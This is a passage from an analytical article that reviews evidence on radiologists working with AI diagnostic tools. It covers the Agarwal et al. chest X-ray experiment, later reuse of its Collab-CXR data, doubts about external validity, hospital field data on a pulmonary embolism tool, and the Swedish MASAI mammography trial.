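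Moehring described two remedies in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. One is to train people to combine probabilities better. The other is to train the AI to focus on information the person is not already using, even if that makes the AI less accurate on its own. Radiologists and the AI would then rely on less of the same evidence, so radiologists would have less to count twice.

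The curve also allows a forecast of what happens as AI improves. The August 2026 version of the paper replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which was right 86.4% of the time with web search. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5%, but their help would add only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy alone. Requiring people to decide every case would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These figures may still overstate the value of human help, because when the researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors by hand, 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous answer key. The forecast also assumes that people would respond to the new model's predictions as they did to the old one's.

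### New uses of the radiologists' readings

The researchers have released the experiment's readings as a public dataset called Collab-CXR, which is valuable to others because few research groups can afford to hire 227 radiologists. In 2024, Yu and colleagues were still offering access on request. Other researchers used the data in two papers from 2026.

Daniel Martin, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, used the study to ask who gains from AI. He had already worked on the question with Andrew Caplin, David Deming and others in a paper published in *Management Science* in 2026. Their participants, recruited online, judged whether people in photographs were over 21. The less accurate participants gained more from AI, and among equally accurate participants, the better calibrated gained more.

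*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* tests whether this holds for professionals. Martin measures calibration as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and average accuracy without AI. A radiologist who happens to read one case badly without AI will look both less skilled and more improved by AI, so for each case he measures skill and calibration on that radiologist's other cases.

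At equal accuracy, radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 percentage points more from AI (p = 0.026). At equal calibration, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.69 points more (p = 0.005). Without controlling for accuracy, calibration did not predict how much radiologists gained. More accurate radiologists tend to be better calibrated but have less room to improve, so the two effects cancel out unless the analysis separates them. When Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier version of the paper in their August 2026 revision, they say that better-calibrated radiologists gain more but leave out the condition of equal accuracy.

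Martin's average accuracy rises from 90.09% without AI to 90.61% with it, while the original study reported no improvement, but the two results use different measures. The original result covers two broad findings and uses the distance between a radiologist's probability and the diagnostic standard. Martin covers 15 findings and counts only whether the radiologist was on the right side of 50%. If a radiologist raises an estimate from 10% to 30% for a disease the patient does not have, accuracy falls under the original measure but does not change under Martin's.

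Most of the 15 findings are also rarer than the main two. AI assistance helped most when the AI's prediction was close to zero, so including rare findings probably favours AI assistance. In design 3, radiologists always read the case without AI first, and the second look could have improved accuracy by itself. A half-point rise on Martin's measure is therefore compatible with no gain on the original measure.

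The calibration result is fragile. It keeps the same direction in all of Martin's checks but often loses statistical significance:

- It narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold when every radiologist counts equally (p = 0.054).
- It is weaker with another standard measure of calibration (p = 0.24), and when radiologists had the patient's clinical history (p = 0.24), as they normally would at work.
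- Of the three designs, only design 3, with its second look, shows it clearly alone (p = 0.009).

Other checks strengthen the result, including one that replaces the Mount Sinai panel with the participants' own average judgment (p = 0.001). Martin had not registered the analysis in advance, and he was testing a theory he had helped to develop. The result is a good reason to run an experiment on calibration training, but hospitals should not yet use it to decide who gets AI.

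In the other paper, *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) use the readings to decide who should handle each case. They start from the fact that people's answers depend on how they see the AI's advice. They train a model to predict the outcome for a given X-ray under three options: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with AI assistance. A simple calculation then picks the option with the best expected result after subtracting the cost of a radiologist's time. If that cost changes, they can redo the calculation without retraining the model. They also prove that, given enough suitable data, the method comes close to the best policy in a specified set.

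For the radiology test, Gao and colleagues used data from the 159 radiologists in design 1 on the two main findings, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality. They trained the model on 259 X-rays and compared it on the other 65 with a policy that handles every case the same way. The score is 1 minus the distance from the diagnostic standard. With no deduction for radiologists' time, sorting the cases raised the score from 0.771 to 0.795 for airspace opacity and from 0.743 to 0.768 for cardiomediastinal abnormality. When 0.10 or more was deducted for consulting a radiologist, the method assigned every case to the AI.

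The gain for airspace opacity suggests that sorting cases can help, though 65 X-rays is a small sample for judging a difference of 0.024. For cardiomediastinal abnormality, the method sent 79% of cases to radiologists but scored 0.768, the same as the AI alone. Gao and colleagues compared their method only with uniform policies, not with the original delegation rule, which sorts cases using just the AI's prediction. It is therefore unclear whether also analysing the image improves the sorting.

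## Whether the result holds in clinical practice

Agarwal and colleagues tried to imitate clinical practice as closely as they could without running a trial on live patients. Most objections to the study's external validity, the extent to which its result holds outside the experiment, follow from its design. The authors raise several of them in the paper.

### Old cases and low stakes

Participants worked remotely, knew that the cases were old, and could not harm anyone by making a mistake. The remote work is the least worrying of these differences from clinical practice, because most participants came from teleradiology companies, which American hospitals routinely use to read scans remotely.

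One of Agarwal and colleagues' two answers to the concern about low stakes is to compare the participants with the Stanford radiologists who first read the same X-rays for real patients. On the two main findings, both groups disagreed with the diagnostic standard 19.4% of the time. The match is less exact across all the findings the AI covers. The participants' error rate was 8.6%, against 6.5% for the Stanford radiologists, if hedged statements in the original reports count as "absent", but there is no real difference if they count as "present".

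This is good evidence that participants made a normal effort. But the comparison uses only cases they read without AI, so it can't show that they used AI normally. A radiologist might study an old X-ray as carefully as a new one and still treat the AI's prediction more casually than at work, where ignoring it could count against them in court.

The other answer comes from a randomised bonus, a $120 gift card for assessments close to the average of an independent group of radiologists. The bonus had no significant effect on accuracy, with or without AI, but this result is imprecise. For cases read without the clinical history, the bonus could still have changed the effect of AI assistance by about a tenth of the average error in either direction.

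The bonus may also have changed how people used the AI. Without the patient's history, seeing the AI's prediction moved estimates 0.033 closer to it among participants who were not offered a bonus, and 0.054 closer among those who could earn one. The difference is statistically significant on its own, but a joint test of all the bonus's effects on closeness to the AI is not (p = 0.17), so it may be due to chance. A gift card is also a poor substitute for the risk of a lawsuit or of harming a patient. The authors leave liability to future research, and its effect isn't obvious. Radiologists would defer more to the AI if they feared blame for overruling it when it was correct, but fear of signing a wrong report might make them more cautious.

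### An older AI that gave only probabilities

CheXpert was an academic model from 2019, but Agarwal and colleagues argue that it resembles later commercial products. That is reasonable for tools that score a fixed list of findings. A more accurate AI would still read the same X-ray as the radiologist, so the radiologist could still count the same evidence twice. This error might do less harm, though, because a better model would probably make fewer predictions in the middle of the scale, where the experiment found most of the harm.

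The experiment may have made the AI look more accurate than it would be at other hospitals, because it tested CheXpert, a model trained on Stanford X-rays, on Stanford patients. The researcher Deena Mousa notes in Works in Progress that a radiology model's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Leaving cases to such a model might therefore be riskier elsewhere than the study's delegation rule implies.

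How the predictions are presented may matter more than the model's age. Participants saw a number for each finding, but not which part of the image it was based on. Many clinical tools flag a case and mark the suspicious area. A radiologist using such a tool never sees a prediction of 40%, so any harm from uncertain predictions would have to occur in some other way.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested whether radiologists are more accurate when they can see which regions of an image led to the AI's score. They asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. All of them saw the AI's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of those regions. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on images with lesions and on those without) was 79.1% for radiologists who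 saw only the score, 83.8% for those who also saw the heatmap, and 82.2% for the AI alone.

The gain came from radiologists accepting the AI's correct predictions more often, 82.1% of the time instead of 72.4%. They also became somewhat worse at catching its errors, overruling 50.8% of its wrong predictions instead of 57.7%. The heatmap seems to have made them more trusting in general, which helped overall because the AI was usually right. Senoner and colleagues had no group without AI, so their experiment can't show whether AI assistance with a heatmap is better than no assistance. It does show that presentation can matter a good deal, so the result for bare probabilities may not carry over to other displays. A heatmap might even reduce signal dependence neglect, by showing radiologists that the AI is reacting to a patch they have already considered, but Senoner and colleagues didn't measure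 that.

The patients were also unusual in having no earlier X-rays. Agarwal and colleagues selected only first encounters rather than withholding earlier images, so the comparison with the Stanford radiologists is fair on this point. But when earlier images exist, a radiologist can check whether a shadow is new, which is contextual information that an AI reading one image lacks. The experiment probably understates what radiologists contribute for patients who have earlier X-rays. It doesn't show whether radiologists would combine that extra information with the AI's prediction any better.

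### Sliders and foreign radiologists

Participants gave probabilities on sliders instead of writing reports, which Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge as the main departure from radiologists' normal work. They divided the slider into six ranges with labels that radiologists use in reports, such as "unlikely" and "possible". The pattern of gains and losses remained when they replaced each answer with the midpoint of its range. It also appeared in the yes-or-no recommendations for treatment or follow-up, which didn't require a probability.

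That largely addresses the concern that the result comes from radiologists' awkwardness with percentages. The concern is harder to dismiss for automation neglect, since the evidence for that error depends on the stated probabilities. The format also required radiologists to give an answer on every broad finding, whereas a written report can leave out a doubtful one.

Only about 14% of participants were based in the United States, and 15% had a degree from an American institution. Agarwal and his coauthors respond that all participants routinely diagnose American patients and that 63% were affiliated with an academic institution. The staff at VinMec, the Vietnamese hospital group, also performed much like the teleradiologists. However, the AI outscored 82% of the radiologists in design 1 but 67% of the VinMec staff in design 2, so its ranking depended somewhat on who took part. The average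 effect of AI assistance was small in both groups, so the participants' nationality casts more doubt on the exact share of radiologists the AI beats than on the main result. Nationality may matter more for liability, since a radiologist abroad may worry less about American courts.

### Expert opinion instead of confirmed disease

The diagnostic standard was the average judgment of five experts who looked at the same X-rays and histories. No case had to be confirmed by a biopsy, a scan or a later illness. Agarwal and colleagues reply that for most chest findings no better standard exists. Doctors can establish that a heart is enlarged, for example, only by imaging, chest surgery or autopsy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often accepts similar expert panels when it evaluates medical AI.

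The researchers also checked whether borderline cases drove the result. For about three in ten judgments on the main findings, the experts' average was not statistically distinguishable from 50%. Without those cases, AI assistance increased the average distance from the standard by 0.007 (standard error 0.004), so there was still no sign of a benefit.

These are good reasons for using the panel, but they don't show that the panel was right. Every alternative standard the researchers tried also rests on radiologists' opinions. If the AI detected disease that the panel missed, the study counted this as an error and scored a radiologist who followed the AI as less accurate. The AI and the panel could also make the same mistake, which would make both look more accurate than they were. Only studies that follow patients until doctors confirm or rule out disease can settle this, and they are much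 easier to run for cancer than for a cloudy patch on a lung.

### Little time to learn

Participants had only a brief introduction to the AI. A radiologist who uses a tool every day for two years learns where it tends to fail. Agarwal and colleagues describe training and experience as open questions.

Design 2 partly tests whether radiologists use the AI better with experience, because the VinMec radiologists each made 120 readings with it in four sessions over at least six weeks. The effect of AI assistance on accuracy barely differed between the first session and the last, so exposure alone doesn't seem to fix the problem, at least not this quickly. The experiment is least able to answer the objection that radiologists could learn from feedback when to believe the AI, because the paper describes no feedback on which answers were right. Hospital radiologists sometimes find out whether they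 were right when a patient returns or a colleague orders another scan.

### The laboratory effect

These separate complaints share a general concern that radiologists may read differently in tests than in the clinic. Breast imaging researchers call this the "laboratory effect". *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) compared nine experienced radiologists' readings of mammograms (breast X-rays) in the clinic with their later readings of the same images in an experiment. On average they did better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and they differed less from one another there.

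Mousa summarises a study of 27 mammography readers that found almost no correlation between a reader's accuracy on a test set and on live patients. The weak correlation may be partly due to noise, because only about seven in every thousand women screened have cancer, so each reader's clinical accuracy is estimated from few cancers.

Other evidence is more favourable to tests. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, gave ten expert readers 200 examinations each that they had previously reported in the clinic. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, test readings agreed with the original reports at 0.72 to 0.73 when readers had the patients' earlier images. Agreement was lowest, at 0.69, when they didn't. A separate group who read the same test twice agreed with themselves at 0.77, so there wasn't much room for higher agreement.

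Soh and colleagues also found that readers tended to do better in the test than in the clinic, the reverse of the 2008 result. They suggest that earlier studies may have favoured the clinic because readers had computer aids or extra images only there. The laboratory effect is therefore a reasonable concern, but its direction is uncertain.

Doubts about the experimental setting affect some of the radiology study's findings more than others. Claims about how well radiologists perform, such as the finding that the AI outscored 78% of them, depend directly on whether the test captured their normal skill. So do claims about which individuals benefit from AI. The study estimates the effect of AI assistance by comparing performance with and without it in the same experiment, so this estimate could still hold if the setting made radiologists slightly worse in both conditions. It would be wrong only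 if the setting changed how radiologists respond to the AI.

### Do doctors defer more in clinics?

Mousa argues that doctors "defer excessively to assistive AI tools in clinical settings" in a way they do not in experiments. She doesn't discuss Agarwal's study, but if she is right, the experimental setting would partly explain why his participants were reluctant to move their assessments towards the AI's.

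Her main example is computer-aided detection, an early form of AI for mammograms. It looked good in trials, and the FDA approved it in 1998. Researchers then examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 American clinics. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer, which suggests that they acted on false alarms.

The other studies she cites are weaker support for a contrast between clinics and experiments:

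- In a 2004 study, 20 breast screening specialists read a set of mammograms with computer prompts and found barely half of the cancers. Another group read the same films without prompts and found 68%. The gap was widest where the software had missed the cancer. Mousa calls this a clinical trial, but from her description it was also a reading exercise on selected films.
- A 2011 review found that clinicians were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision when a system gave them incorrect guidance. As she reports it, this compares people with and without bad advice, not clinics with experiments.

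The evidence shows that doctors sometimes defer to a machine when they shouldn't, including in experiments, but it doesn't establish that they do so more often in clinical practice.

If radiologists defer to the AI more in clinical practice than they did in the experiment, that would help where the AI correctly rules a finding out, but it would worsen the double counting of evidence that the radiologist and the AI share. The average effect of AI assistance in a hospital could therefore be positive or negative.

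### Five years of AI in one hospital system

Field data can at least show what radiologists do with real patients. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Chenhao Tan and Alexander Zentefis studied an FDA-cleared tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Their data cover 117,063 CT scans and 389 radiologists at eight sites, although about 54,000 of the scans predate the AI. The tool gives a yes-or-no answer. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows the key image with a heatmap.

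Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of its positive results in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. This change took far longer than design 2, which lasted about six weeks, so there is good reason to doubt that the experiment captured how experienced users behave.

The falling rejection rate does not by itself show that radiologists are learning to use the AI well, because they can agree with it more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose that 20 of every 100 flags are false alarms, and that radiologists at first reject 30 flags, including all 20 false alarms and 10 real clots. They make 10 errors. Later, their rejection rate falls to 12%. If all 12 rejected flags are false alarms, they make 8 errors, because they accept the other 8 false alarms. If 6 are false alarms and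 6 are real clots, they make 20 errors, because they accept 14 false alarms and reject 6 real clots.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues accept this and suggest that the trend could be explained by learning, automation bias, or pressure to go along with the AI to avoid liability. Their outcome data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the AI was introduced and 10.3% afterwards, and patient mortality was roughly unchanged. However, the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75% over the same period, so a change in the mix of patients could hide an effect of the AI.

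Repeat scans offer only limited evidence of whether radiologists were right to reject the AI's flags. When patients had another scan within 30 days of a rejected flag, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 65% of cases and both found one in 31%. But fewer than 4% of patients had a repeat scan, and a clot can form or dissolve between scans.

These figures do not contradict the experiment's finding of automation neglect either, because the hospital data do not record what a radiologist would have concluded without the AI. A radiologist who accepts a flag may have been persuaded by it or may have already seen the clot, and alerts nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan. Agarwal and colleagues had the same radiologist read the same case with and without the AI to distinguish between these possibilities.

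Radiologists also varied widely around these averages, as they did in the experiment. Those most inclined to disagree (the 95th percentile) rejected about 65% of flags at first, 30% by year two and about 50% by year five. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the tool's staggered introduction to estimate its causal effects, including on diagnostic skill. Those estimates would check the experiment's findings much more directly than agreement rates do.

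### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that AI can improve radiologists' work with real patients comes from MASAI, a randomised trial within Sweden's national breast screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). The trial assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI.

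The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

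The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. AusDoc's headline reported this as a 12% reduction, but chance could easily have produced a difference of that size (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial was designed to show only that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it did. The evidence that AI raised the share of cancers caught is stronger, but that rise mainly reflects the extra cancers found at screening, some of which might not have caused symptoms for years.

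MASAI's finding that radiologists with AI detected more disease does not directly contradict Agarwal's result, because the two studies tested different things. Agarwal and colleagues compared a single radiologist working with and without an AI prediction, while MASAI compared reading by two radiologists to a workflow in which the AI decided how many people would look at each scan and then assisted them. Gommers and colleagues did not vary the sorting and the assistance separately, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed. It does rule out a broad reading of Agarwal's experiment, that radiologists who see an AI's output can't do better than those working without it.

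MASAI's sorting gives some support to using AI to direct radiologists' attention. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test the part of the delegation rule that leaves clear cases to the AI alone. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that comes closer. Researchers used 30,724 past breast scans to calculate what would happen if radiologists read only those the AI rated high-risk. Reading work would fall by about 70%, and the programme would miss 2.7% of the cancers it had found at screening. Like the delegation rule, the calculation can't show how radiologists would read the remaining cases if they knew the AI had picked them out.
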